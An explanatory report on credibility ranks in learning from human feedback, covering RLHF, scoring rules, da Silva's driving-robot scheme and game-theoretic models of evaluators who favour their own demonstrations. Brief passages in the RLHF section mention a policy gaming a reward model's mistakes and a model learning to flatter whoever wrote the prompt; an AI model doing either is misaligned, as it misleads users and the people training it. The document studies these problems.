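# Credibility ranks for human feedback, and whether they stop evaluators from favouring their own demonstrations

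## Background: people who both teach a machine and judge it

A credibility rank is a number that sets how much a person's feedback counts when training a machine. It rises or falls with how their earlier feedback turned out, as in a 2009 scheme for training a driving robot. A demonstrator performs a task so that a machine can learn from the example, while an evaluator judges what the machine or another person has done. Often one person does both, and someone who has shown a machine how to behave has a reason to praise behaviour that resembles their own and to mark down behaviour that resembles a rival's. This report calls that self-favouring, and credibility ranks are one proposed remedy.

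### How machines learn from people

Learning from demonstrations is the simplest case. A person does the task, and a program records what the person did in each situation and adjusts itself until it acts much the same way in similar situations. It copies the demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones.

A critique is a positive or negative judgement of one piece of behaviour. It takes less skill than a demonstration, since many people who could not write a clear summary can recognise one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual forms, which are a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and a score from 1 to 5. Developers of language models more often ask for a comparison, in which the evaluator picks the better of two outputs. A model can learn from this choice even if both outputs are wrong.

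Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a training signal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the standard recipe when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at the company OpenAI. They began with demonstrations: model answers for about 13,000 prompts, which they used to train a language model by imitation. Next, evaluators ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. From these labels the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score. The scores have a definite meaning. If outputs A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A is

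1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm shifted the language model's policy (its rule for choosing what to produce) towards higher scores. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation model, because training for higher scores alone leads to answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

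A reward model trained on pooled labels applies any slant in them to every answer it scores, including answers no person has read, so it matters who the evaluators were. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons and carried out the main evaluations of the finished model. A separate group of evaluators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. That is decent evidence that the team as a whole was not just favouring its own style, but it doesn't show whether individual contractors favoured outputs that resembled their own answers. According to Lambert, it is also still an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies. The concern is that the model learns to flatter whoever wrote the prompt.

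RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers train directly on the result of the check. They also use AI models to produce some of the preference labels, but the leading companies don't publish what share.

### Two people and a dishwasher

Suppose Ana and Ben work in a canteen and teach a robot to load the dishwasher. Ana packs the racks tightly and Ben leaves gaps. The robot tries both ways, Ana and Ben each rate both loads from 0 to 10, and the robot adopts the way with the higher total. Privately, they agree that the tight load deserves 7 and the gapped load 6, but each would rather work beside a robot that loads the dishwasher their way.

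| What they do | Ana's ratings (tight, gapped) | Ben's ratings (tight, gapped) | Totals | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 14 to 12 | Tight |
| Ben marks Ana's way down | 7, 6 | 4, 6 | 11 to 12 | Gapped |
| Both go to extremes | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10 to 10 | Coin toss |
| Ana alone returns to honesty | 7, 6 | 0, 10 | 7 to 16 | Gapped |

Ben can get his way by taking only three points off Ana's load, and Ana can do the same to him. When both have pushed their scores as far as the scale allows, the ratings reflect who taught which method and give no information about the loads.

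Evaluators who favour their own demonstrations aren't necessarily lying, though. Ben may leave gaps because he thinks gaps are better, in which case his low mark for a tight load is his honest opinion, and rewarding honesty won't change it. His track record might still be a reason to give his opinions less weight.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that people pursuing their own ends produce the result the designer wants. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats RLHF as a mechanism design problem because the people who label outputs may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and the rules they work under affect which preferences the developer sees.

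An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the canteen, honest rating is not an equilibrium, because Ben does better by shading his ratings. Mutual exaggeration is an equilibrium, because Ana would go from an even chance of winning to certain defeat if she alone returned to honesty. The goal for the canteen is a truthful critiquing equilibrium, in which every evaluator criticises honestly and none would gain by being the only one to stop.

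A scheme is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice, given what is assumed about the others. Strategyproofness is the stronger form, in which honesty is best whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines an RLHF method as strategyproof if, whatever data the others submit, an evaluator who labels according to their true preferences can expect to like the final policy at least as much as if they had labelled according to any false ones. The paper also defines an approximate version, in which lying may bring some gain but never more than a stated small amount.

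The two standards give different results if the canteen starts paying Ana and Ben whenever their ratings match. Ana then does best by rating honestly if she expects Ben to be honest and to see roughly what she sees, but by giving everything a 10 if she expects him to do that. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium but not strategyproof, and giving everything a 10 is also an equilibrium. Economists have designed more careful payments of this kind, known as peer prediction, for cases where nobody can observe the truth directly.

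### Wanting the outcome and wanting the weight

Whether a scheme makes honesty pay depends on what the evaluators want, and researchers have assumed two quite different things.

An outcome-seeking evaluator wants the trained machine to behave as they prefer. The evaluators in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model are of this type, since they care about the final policy and use their labels to shift it. An influence-seeking evaluator wants the largest possible weight, whatever the machine ends up doing. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) assumes this second type in its mathematics, where each evaluator maximises the sum of their weights over the whole period of training.

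When a system averages ratings, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Say Ana thinks a load deserves 6 and expects Ben to give it 2. If she rates it 6, the average will be 4, but she can get the 6 she wants by rating it 10. Hao and Duan mention this trick of giving an extreme score of 0 or 10 to drag the average towards the rater's real view. The canteen could find out later how good the load was and reduce the weight of anyone whose rating was far off. Then, if Ana cares only about her weight, she reports what she believes. If she cares about the robot, she has to compare what she gains by exaggerating now with the influence she loses later. In the last round of training she has no later influence to lose, so she may as well exaggerate.

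Hao and Duan describe evaluators who want weight so that they can pull the system towards their own preferences, but in their formula evaluators maximise only the weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that evaluators care about the final policy. That seems right for a volunteer with strong views about how a chatbot should discuss politics. A contractor whose pay or renewal depends on a high rank is closer to Hao and Duan's formula. A proof that such contractors will be honest gives no assurance about evaluators who care about the policy itself.

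### Proper scoring rules

Evaluators who seek influence will be honest only if the rule that updates their weight is chosen carefully. The tool for this comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts that in 1950 Brier looked for a way to score probability forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". He made the penalty the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

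Say Ben believes there is a probability of 0.6 that a load will come out without a chipped plate. If he reports 0.6, he expects to pay

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

If he reports 0.8, he expects to pay

0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.024 + 0.256 = 0.28.

For a belief *p* and a report *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Ben can't change the first term, which comes from real uncertainty about the plates. The second term is zero only when he reports what he believes. A scoring rule is proper if reporting your true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

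Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One pays people the probability they assigned to whatever happened. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists this linear score among the rules in common use that are not proper. Under it, Ben expects to earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if he reports honestly and 0.60 if he claims to be certain, so he has an incentive to overstate his confidence.

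Properness guarantees only that honesty gives the best expected score, but an outcome-seeking evaluator also cares about what the robot does. Suppose that each extra 0.01 on Ben's reported probability nudges the robot towards his method, and that the nudge is worth 0.001 to him in the same units as the charge. Reporting 0.65 instead of his honest 0.6 then gains him 0.005 and raises his expected charge by only 0.0025. The increase is small because it grows with the square of the lie. If the canteen makes the charge ten times as heavy, his best report falls to 0.605, which is much closer to his true belief but still slightly too high.

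The choice among proper rules also affects a credibility rank, partly because it determines how much one confident mistake counts. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Under the squared error, the largest possible penalty for a single forecast is 1. Under the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, a person who even once gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

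### What credibility could mean

All of this scoring assumes there is a result to score against, and whether there is one depends on the evaluators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Evaluators can apply the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time for. They can provide evidence about something the designer doesn't know. Or they can have the authority to decide, as a representative group of the public does when a question needs settling and has no correct answer. An evaluator's judgement counts as evidence because of what it says and how well it tracks the facts, whereas it carries authority because of who the evaluator is.

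When evaluators act as an extension of the designer, their credibility is their agreement with the designer. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this class, partly because its makers marked down applicants for labelling work who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. When evaluators provide evidence about facts, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, their credibility is their accuracy, and a proper scoring rule is a good way to measure it.

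Evidence about a community's attitudes is harder to score. If the question is how offensive people find a phrase, the designer wants to learn the spread of opinion, and an evaluator who disagrees with the majority has made no mistake. Scoring evaluators' own reactions against the majority would just silence the minority. The designer could still score their guesses at what share of the community would object, because a survey can check those guesses.

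A credibility rank does not make sense when evaluators' feedback counts because of their authority, since there is no correct answer for them to give. A designer who reduces a representative's weight for disagreeing defeats the purpose of having representatives. Coyne makes the same complaint about developers who treat evaluators as legitimate stakeholders and then drop them from the pool for dissent.

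In practice, instructions often leave evaluators' roles unclear. InstructGPT's evaluators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that they could not tell whether this meant company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If ranks were computed from such answers, some people would rank lower only because they read the instruction differently. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and handling each in its own way. The same reasoning suggests a separate rank for each dimension, since someone with a good record on drug doses may not be a good judge of tone.

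A credibility rank is easiest to compute where results can be checked, but where a program can check them cheaply, developers now have less need of an evaluator's opinion. Ranks are more useful where checks are slow or expensive, because an evaluator can earn a reputation on the few cases somebody verifies and carry it over to the rest. That works only if people behave the same way in both kinds of case. Ben knows that the canteen counts chipped plates but never measures how easy a load is to empty, so he can report every chip accurately and still slant what he writes about emptying the machine.

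## The 2009 driving robot and its credibility ranks

*Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators* (da Silva, 2009), a four-page paper for a symposium on machines that learn from human teachers, describes a married couple who want a robot to drive their children to school. One drives aggressively and the other passively, and they have agreed to disagree about which way is better. This report calls the aggressive driver Maya and the passive one Leo.

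Da Silva rejects letting one of the couple do all the teaching as unfair, because neither style is better everywhere. Passive driving sometimes prevents an accident, and bolder driving sometimes saves a lot of time at little extra risk. Both parents are also handing over a job they do now, so the robot's driving should keep some trace of each. The robot therefore has to learn which style suits which situation from Maya and Leo alone.

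### Stage one: the demonstrations

Each parent drives the route several times. The robot records pairs (*p*, *a*), where *p* is what it perceives at a given moment and *a* is what the parent does. Its sensors are imperfect, so *p* may differ from what is on the road, but da Silva assumes they are good enough for the robot to learn the task.

All the pairs go into one knowledge base, *M*. To drive, the robot looks up its current perception in *M* and takes the recorded action. If nothing matches exactly, it can use the most similar entry, found by a nearest-neighbour search.

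Maya and Leo recorded their pairs independently, so some of them conflict. At a four-second gap in the traffic, Maya pulls out and Leo waits, and *M* contains both responses. A robot that starts to pull out like Maya and then brakes like Leo could be more dangerous than one that copies either driver consistently. Da Silva warns of such "random crossover combinations" and adds a second stage to resolve them.

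Researchers still study mixed demonstrations, though often without rivalry between the demonstrators. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate each demonstrator's expertise from the demonstrations, defining it as the probability that a given pair came from the best possible policy. They model people as more or less reliable imitators of one ideal driver. But Maya and Leo have different ideals, and neither is simply a worse version of the other.

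### Stage two: the critiques

The robot now drives the route in simulation, and each parent gives feedback on the run. Every pair in *M* has acquired a third element, *c*, which measures the robot's confidence that *a* is a good response to *p*. When feedback arrives from person *i*, the robot updates each pair it used in that run:

*c* := *c* + *r*ᵢ · *f*(feedback)

The sign := means "becomes". The credibility rank of person *i* is *r*ᵢ, and *f* turns their feedback into a number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. On later drives, the robot is less likely to use a pair with low confidence.

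Suppose the robot pulls out into a four-second gap using one of Maya's pairs, which has a confidence of 1, and *f* is 0.2 for praise and −0.2 for criticism. If Leo has a rank of 1 and criticises the run, the pair's confidence falls to 0.8. If his rank is 0.5, it falls only to 0.9. If both have a rank of 1 and Maya praises the same run, she restores the 0.2 that Leo took off, because opposite critiques from people of equal rank cancel out.

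Da Silva took this two-stage procedure from Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007), in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*. In their method, a single teacher demonstrates a task and then critiques the robot's attempts at it. They argue that this suits people, who are generally better at judging a performance than at working out what feedback an algorithm needs. In their version, the size of *f* is the inverse of the distance between what the robot perceived and the recorded perception it relied on, so a critique counts for 0.5 at a distance of 2 and 0.2 at a distance of 5. A critique therefore penalises a demonstration less when the robot has applied it to a rather different situation.

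Argall and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to intercept a ball. The teacher's critiques made the robot more successful and more efficient. A follow-up paper, *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2009), reports that a robot trained with critiques eventually outperformed its teacher on both measures. That is a good reason to ask for critiques as well as demonstrations.

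But the teacher in those experiments had no rival, and so no reason to slant the feedback. Da Silva expects Maya and Leo to favour their own driving if left to themselves. Their critiques would then add little to what the robot already has from stage one. The credibility rank, da Silva's main addition to the earlier method, is meant to prevent this.

### How the robot updates the ranks

Everyone starts with the same rank, *r*₀. After each critique the robot applies a second rule:

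*r*ᵢ := *r*ᵢ + α · result(feedback)

The result is +1 if the feedback led to an improvement, −1 if it led to a decline, and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets how far a rank moves in one step.

To apply this rule the robot needs a definition of improvement that both parents would accept. Economists usually describe what a person wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Da Silva takes the parents' utility functions to be unknown and assumes only that the parents care about a known list of aspects, such as the number of crashes and the length of the ride, and that their preferences over each aspect are comonotonic. This means that for any two values *x* and *y* of the same aspect,

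Maya finds *x* at least as good as *y* if and only if Leo does.

Both parents prefer fewer crashes and a shorter ride, but they may disagree about how much longer a ride they would accept to avoid a crash.

Da Silva describes this as a weak assumption, but whether it holds depends on which aspects the designer lists. If the list includes speed, the assumption fails, because Maya likes to go fast and Leo doesn't. The designer can leave speed out, but then the ranks don't reflect it, even if it is what Leo cares about most.

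Given comonotonic preferences, the robot can compare two drives with a Pareto test. The second drive is a Pareto improvement on the first if it is better in at least one aspect and worse in none, and a decline if it is worse in at least one and better in none. Say a drive has 1 crash and takes 12 minutes, and the parents then give feedback. If the next drive has no crashes and takes 11 minutes, the result is +1. If it has 2 crashes and takes 13 minutes, the result is −1. If it has no crashes but takes 15 minutes, the result is 0, because Maya and Leo may disagree about whether avoiding the crash was worth three extra minutes.

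The table shows Leo's rank over five drives, with *r*₀ = 1 and α = 0.1. For simplicity, only Leo gives feedback, once after each drive.

| Drive | Crashes | Minutes | Compared with the drive before | Result | Leo's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | – | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | Safer and shorter | +1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | More crashes and longer | −1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | Safer but longer | 0 | 1.0 |
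| 5 | 0 | 14 | Equally safe and shorter | +1 | 1.1 |

The table doesn't record what Leo said because the rule doesn't use it. Praise and criticism both earn +1 if the next drive is better. The rank is therefore quite unlike a proper scoring rule's score. Leo could make an accurate remark about one junction and lose rank because the robot then hit something at another.

The paper is also unclear about which drives to compare. Da Silva compares the drive after a critique with "the initial execution", which could mean the drive just before the critique or the very first one. Both readings give the same results for drives 2, 3 and 4. On drive 5, Leo would get 0 instead of +1 if the comparison were with the first drive, because drive 5 was safer but two minutes longer. Comparing with the drive just before the critique seems the better reading. Otherwise, once the robot had completed a drive in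 11 minutes with 0 crashes, Leo would earn another +1 every time it repeated that drive.

The rule also has no lower limit. Da Silva expects the rank of a parent who keeps defending an ineffective style to fall until their feedback has no meaningful effect. From a rank of 1, ten more declines than improvements would bring Leo's rank to 0. One more decline would bring it to −0.1, and his praise would then lower the robot's confidence while his criticism raised it. A designer would have to keep the rank from falling below 0.

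### When the Pareto test gives no answer

Drives 2, 3 and 5 are checkable rounds, where the result is enough to tell whether things got better, so nobody has to ask the parents. Drive 4 is a trade-off round, where one aspect improves and another worsens.

How often a round is checkable depends on how many aspects the designer measures. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out the probability for two arbitrary outcomes, assuming that the aspects are independent and that ties are rare enough to ignore. Each of the *m* aspects is then like a coin toss. The chance that they all favour the second outcome is 1/2^*m*, and the chance that they all favour the first is the same, so one outcome beats the other with probability

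2 × 1/2^*m* = 1/2^(*m*−1).

The fraction is one half with two aspects and one in sixteen with five. If a designer added comfort, fuel and noise to the list for completeness, most critiques would not affect the ranks.

The probability is lower still when the aspects conflict, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. Crashes and minutes are likely to conflict if the robot moves between Leo's style and Maya's. This is a problem for the scheme, because the couple disagrees about precisely these trade-offs between safety and time, and the ranks don't change when one comes up.

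Ties in the number of crashes cause a different problem. Competent drivers rarely crash, so most pairs of drives would have no crashes, and the length of the ride alone would decide the result. Feedback that makes the robot more aggressive would then earn +1 almost every time. When the robot did crash on a faster drive, the result would be 0 rather than −1, because the drive was still shorter. Maya's rank could climb steadily while she taught the robot to take risks that Leo was right to worry about. The designer could reduce this bias by counting near misses, or by averaging over many simulated drives before each update.

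### Who gets the credit when both parents critique

So far only Leo has given feedback. In the model, every demonstrator is supposed to give the robot feedback on its latest run, but it is not clear whether the robot drives again after each critique or waits until it has them all. If it drives again each time, it can at least connect a change with one person, although earlier critiques and luck may have contributed. If it waits, it has two critiques and only one result. The attribution problem is working out how much of the result each person caused.

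Say Maya praises the robot for pulling out into a short gap and Leo criticises it for the same thing. The robot then improves from 1 crash and 12 minutes to 0 crashes and 11 minutes on its next drive. Both parents get +1 and their ranks rise to 1.1, even though they gave opposite feedback. Neither caused the improvement, because their ranks were equal and their critiques cancelled out, leaving the robot's confidence unchanged. The drive was better because the robot chooses partly by chance and happened to use different pairs.

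The same thing happens in every later round. If both parents critique every run and always share the result, their ranks go up and down together. If they also contradict each other every time, the robot's confidence never changes, and *M* stays exactly as it was at the end of stage one. The ranks can separate only if the parents take turns or one of them sometimes stays silent.

Economists have studied a similar problem in paying teams. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied workers whose individual effort nobody can observe. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, goes through the proof that no way of sharing out exactly what the team earns can make the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. When output falls, nobody knows who shirked, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each worker, and the cuts add up to more than the team has lost. The theorem doesn't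 carry over to credibility ranks, because they aren't shares of a fixed sum and the robot can lower both at once, but the robot has the same difficulty telling who was responsible.

One solution is to ask what would have happened without a given person. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari studied groups of computer programs working towards a common goal. A program that receives only the group's score has trouble telling its own effect from everyone else's. They rewarded each program with the difference between the group's score and the score the group would have had if that program's move were replaced by a fixed one. In a test where the programs had to pack 20 items into as few bins as possible, 72% of runs with this reward came within one bin of the best result, compared with none when every program received the group's score.

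The driving robot could do something similar, since it drives in simulation. After hearing from both parents, it could make one test drive using both critiques, another without Leo's and a third without Maya's. If leaving out Leo's critique makes the drive worse and leaving out Maya's changes nothing, Leo gets +1 and Maya gets 0. Designers of rating systems have also credited each rating with the change it caused. The robot would need to repeat each test drive many times to avoid mistaking luck for a parent's contribution.

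This comparison fails when two people make the same useful point. If either parent's critique alone would shorten the ride by three minutes, and both together would also shorten it by three, then removing one changes nothing and neither parent gets credit. The Shapley value, a standard method for dividing credit in a group, solves this by averaging what each person contributes over all the orders in which people could have joined. Whichever parent comes first saves three minutes and the other saves none, so each gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 minutes of credit.

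Researchers have recently applied the Shapley value to the preference data that developers use to train language models. Computing it directly requires training a separate model for every combination of data sources, which takes 2^*n* − 1 training runs for *n* sources, or 1,023 for ten. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) shows that one run per source is enough for a common family of training methods, provided that each run reaches its exact optimum, which real training only approximates. The method also needs a single score for the quality of each resulting model, and the researchers found that a source's share of the credit varied with the reward model that supplied the score. Da Silva has no such score, because Maya and Leo don't agree on how to weigh crashes against minutes.

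Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each human judgement improved or harmed a reward model's performance on a small validation set. They used these estimates to flag suspicious labels in a public dataset of human preferences. People reviewed 100 of the flagged examples and judged 47 to be mislabelled. The method needs a validation set that everyone trusts. If Maya chose the examples of good driving for it, the method would rate Leo's critiques as harmful.

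### What the paper claims and what it lacks

Da Silva argues that a reputation mechanism is "sufficient" to get cooperative behaviour from people who would otherwise compete, because a parent who keeps praising an ineffective style will lose rank. Parents need to keep their rank to go on promoting their own style, so they have to judge each drive carefully.

This motive is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment and no proof that the motive is strong enough. The tests by Argall and colleagues can't supply that evidence, because they involved neither rivals nor ranks. Da Silva acknowledges that the claim of incentive-compatibility still needs an objective measure to validate it. The paper also leaves for later the questions of how good the resulting policies are and how satisfied the demonstrators would be with them.

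The missing utility functions matter most for the claim about incentives. Leaving them out lets the robot score a drive without knowing how Maya weighs crashes against minutes. But whether honest criticism is an equilibrium depends on what the parents want, which da Silva doesn't specify.

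## When honest criticism pays in the driving-robot scheme

Testing da Silva's claim about incentives requires an assumption about what Maya and Leo want. The model below is this report's own and is much simpler than any real training process.

### Parents who care only about the results

Suppose each parent cares only about the aspects the robot measures, and is better off whenever one aspect improves and the others stay the same. Say each minute of driving lowers either parent's satisfaction by 1 unit, while a crash lowers Maya's by 2 units and Leo's by 10. If the robot goes from 1 crash and 12 minutes to 0 crashes and 11 minutes, Maya's total rises from −14 to −11 and Leo's from −22 to −11. The totals would differ with other penalties, but a Pareto improvement would still please both parents, because every aspect that changes raises both totals.

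In a checkable round, then, the parents want the same thing. If Leo can see that a change makes the drive both safer and shorter, he has no reason to criticise it, even without a rank to protect.

Now suppose the robot goes from 1 crash and 12 minutes to 0 crashes and 15 minutes. Leo's total rises from −22 to −15, but Maya's falls from −14 to −15. Maya has a reason to condemn the new drive, and she can do so as harshly as she likes without changing her rank, because the Pareto test returns 0.

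The ranks therefore change only in rounds where the outcome causes no conflict between the parents. In trade-off rounds, where their interests do conflict, a parent can favour their own demonstrations without losing rank. This objection is hard to answer, since the Pareto test is fair to both parents only because it never favours one over the other. The ranks may still show which parent is better at spotting what causes crashes, but measuring that skill gives neither parent a reason to be honest.

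The argument has one gap. The robot reuses its recorded pairs, so praising one of Maya's pairs makes the robot more likely to drive her way later, perhaps in a trade-off that matters to Leo. He might mark down a drive that was better in every respect just to keep her style from spreading. In that case he acts like someone who values his own style for itself, and the rank now has dishonest criticism to deter.

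### A parent who values the style itself

Suppose Leo likes gentle driving even where it makes nobody safer. A share λ of the rounds is checkable and the rest are trade-off rounds, and Leo can tell which is which when he gives his critique. In a checkable round, an honest critique raises his rank by α and a self-favouring one lowers it by α. This assumes, in the scheme's favour, that the robot always credits the right person and that luck plays no part.

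A critique moves the robot's confidence in proportion to the critic's rank, so let Leo's gain from one self-favouring critique equal his rank *r*. He values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

In trade-off rounds Leo always favours his own style. In a checkable round he has to compare two amounts. A lie gains him *r* at once, but it leaves his rank 2α lower than honesty would have, because he loses α and also misses the α he would have earned. He then has 2α less to use in every later trade-off round. Those make up a share 1 − λ of all rounds, and the discounted value of one unit in every later round is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays only while

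*r* ≤ 2α(1 − λ)δ/(1 − δ).

With α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the limit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 19 = 1.9. If Leo's rank starts at 1 and he is honest in every checkable round, it reaches 2.0 after the tenth such round. From then on, he gains more than he loses by lying. The gain from lying grows with his rank while the penalty stays at 0.2, so the scheme deters newcomers from lying but not evaluators who have earned a high rank through honesty.

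The limit falls as λ rises, so more checking makes honesty harder to sustain. When nine rounds in ten are checkable, the limit is 0.38 and Leo would lie from the start. At λ = 1 it is 0. An evaluator who is honest in every checkable round can use a high rank to favour himself only in trade-off rounds. When there are none, Leo gains nothing from credibility unless he misuses it. In Da Silva's account of the motive, too, the parents guard their rank so that they can keep advocating their own style.

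### Building up trust in order to spend it

The limit of 1.9 applies to someone who is weighing a single lie and means to be honest in every checkable round afterwards. If Leo also plans later lies, rank is worth more to him and he waits longer before telling the first one. His best plan is to be honest in checkable rounds until his rank passes

α(2 − λ)δ/(1 − δ),

which is 2.85 with the same numbers. After that he lies whenever he is above the limit and is honest whenever he is below it. Near the limit he lies in about half the checkable rounds, so he puts his rank to use in 75% of all rounds instead of 50%, and 0.2 × 0.75 × 19 = 2.85. Starting from 1, he is honest in 19 checkable rounds, reaches 2.9 and tells his first lie in the twentieth. Even at λ = 1 he would build his rank up to the new limit, 1.9, purely to misuse it.

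Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied this pattern in a model where a person must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the listener's interests and always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the listener wants. An enemy gains by giving accurate advice until the listener relies on it, then lying when enough is at stake. In the model, the adviser knows the facts for certain, so one false report proves that the adviser is an enemy.

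Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to advisers with imperfect information, such as insiders and market gurus whose announcements move share prices. An honest guru is now sometimes wrong. Say investors think a guru is equally likely to be honest or a liar, and that an honest guru is right 75% of the time while a liar who always reverses the truth as they see it is right 25% of the time. After one wrong tip, the probability that the guru is honest falls from 50% to

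0.5 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 25%.

Credibility doesn't fall to zero, and a few good tips will raise it again. Benabou and Laroque found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

The switch from honesty to lying at a high rank also has a close parallel in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022). The paper models an institution, such as a health agency, that wants the public to take precautions every day, whereas the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. The public thinks the agency may be a type that raises false alarms only at a fixed, tolerable rate, and the agency's reputation is the probability the public gives to this. In the agency's best equilibrium, it raises the alarm every day once its reputation is very high, and the public still believes it. At lower levels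 it mixes truth and lies, and in nearly all of the paper's computations it tells the truth less often as its reputation rises. This public draws rational conclusions from everything it sees, while the robot just adds and subtracts α, so the pattern doesn't depend on the crudeness of da Silva's rule.

There is some evidence that people manage their credibility like this. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) describes an experiment in which leaders recommended whether a group should invest, and investment often benefited the leader more than the followers. Leaders passed up chances to give advice that might have paid them, which made followers more likely to take their later recommendations.

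### Penalties in proportion to rank

The mismatch between a growing gain and a fixed penalty is easy to repair. Let a lie cost a fraction φ of the rank, and let the rank otherwise stay constant. A lie still gains Leo *r*, but he now loses φ*r* in every later trade-off round. The rank cancels out, and honesty pays in checkable rounds if

φ(1 − λ)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, a φ of about 0.105 is enough to make lying unprofitable at any rank. The penalty is proportional to rank, so a lie lowers an evaluator at rank 1 by about 0.1 and one at rank 10 by about 1. Delaying a lie doesn't help, because it would be just as unprofitable at any later rank. Multiplicative weight updates, which many learning algorithms use to combine advisers, also cut weights proportionally.

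The table compares the two kinds of penalty, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95.

| Share of rounds that are checkable (λ) | Fixed penalty: limit if Leo plans no later lies | Fixed penalty: limit under Leo's best plan | Proportional penalty: smallest φ that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.42 | 3.61 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 2.85 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.09 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.90 | None |

The last row shows that the repair is incomplete. Once more than about 95% of rounds are checkable, Leo would lie even if he lost his whole rank for it. In every row he also still favours himself in the trade-off rounds, because being able to do so is what makes his rank worth protecting. The proportional penalty therefore makes him honest only about things a result can check.

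A designer who wants honesty in every round has to make rank valuable for some other reason, and pay is the obvious one. The designer also has to stop Leo from knowing in advance which critiques a result will check. That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because nobody knows how the next drive will turn out when they critique the last one. Suppose that in every round Leo receives *w* for each unit of rank, measured in the same units as his gain from lying. If he lies, he gains *r*, and with probability λ he is caught out and loses φ*r* of rank, which would have earned him *w*φ*r* in each later round. Honesty then pays in all rounds, trade-offs included, if

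φλ*w*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

With *w* = 1 and the other numbers as before, φ again has to be about 0.105. More checking now helps, because λ has replaced 1 − λ. This depends on *w*, though, which may be large for a contractor who relies on the income and close to zero for a parent who wants the car driven gently. Leo could also learn to recognise the arguments about safety and time that usually end in a trade-off, and would then be free to slant his critiques of those.

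### Luck and missing evidence

Results are noisy. Suppose the result in a checkable round favours the right side only 80% of the time, perhaps because the robot met different traffic. An honest critique then earns +α with probability 0.8 and −α with probability 0.2, while a lie earns +α with probability 0.2 and −α with probability 0.8. The average difference between them shrinks from 2α to 0.6 × 2α, and the limit under da Silva's fixed penalty falls from 1.9 to 1.14. Leo would exceed that limit as soon as he had two more good results than bad ones.

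Noise also causes problems under the proportional penalty, though less obviously. Honest evaluators now lose rank through bad luck, so their rank is worth less to them and they have less reason to protect it. At 80% accuracy, and with rank again valuable only for self-favouring in trade-off rounds, φ has to rise from 0.105 to 0.263. At that penalty, an honest evaluator loses on average 2.6% of their rank per round and can expect to have about 7% left after 100 rounds. If the results are right less than about 70% of the time, no penalty is large enough. Since the bad luck affects everybody, a designer could rescale all the ranks now and then, or could wait for the average of many simulated drives before taking rank away.

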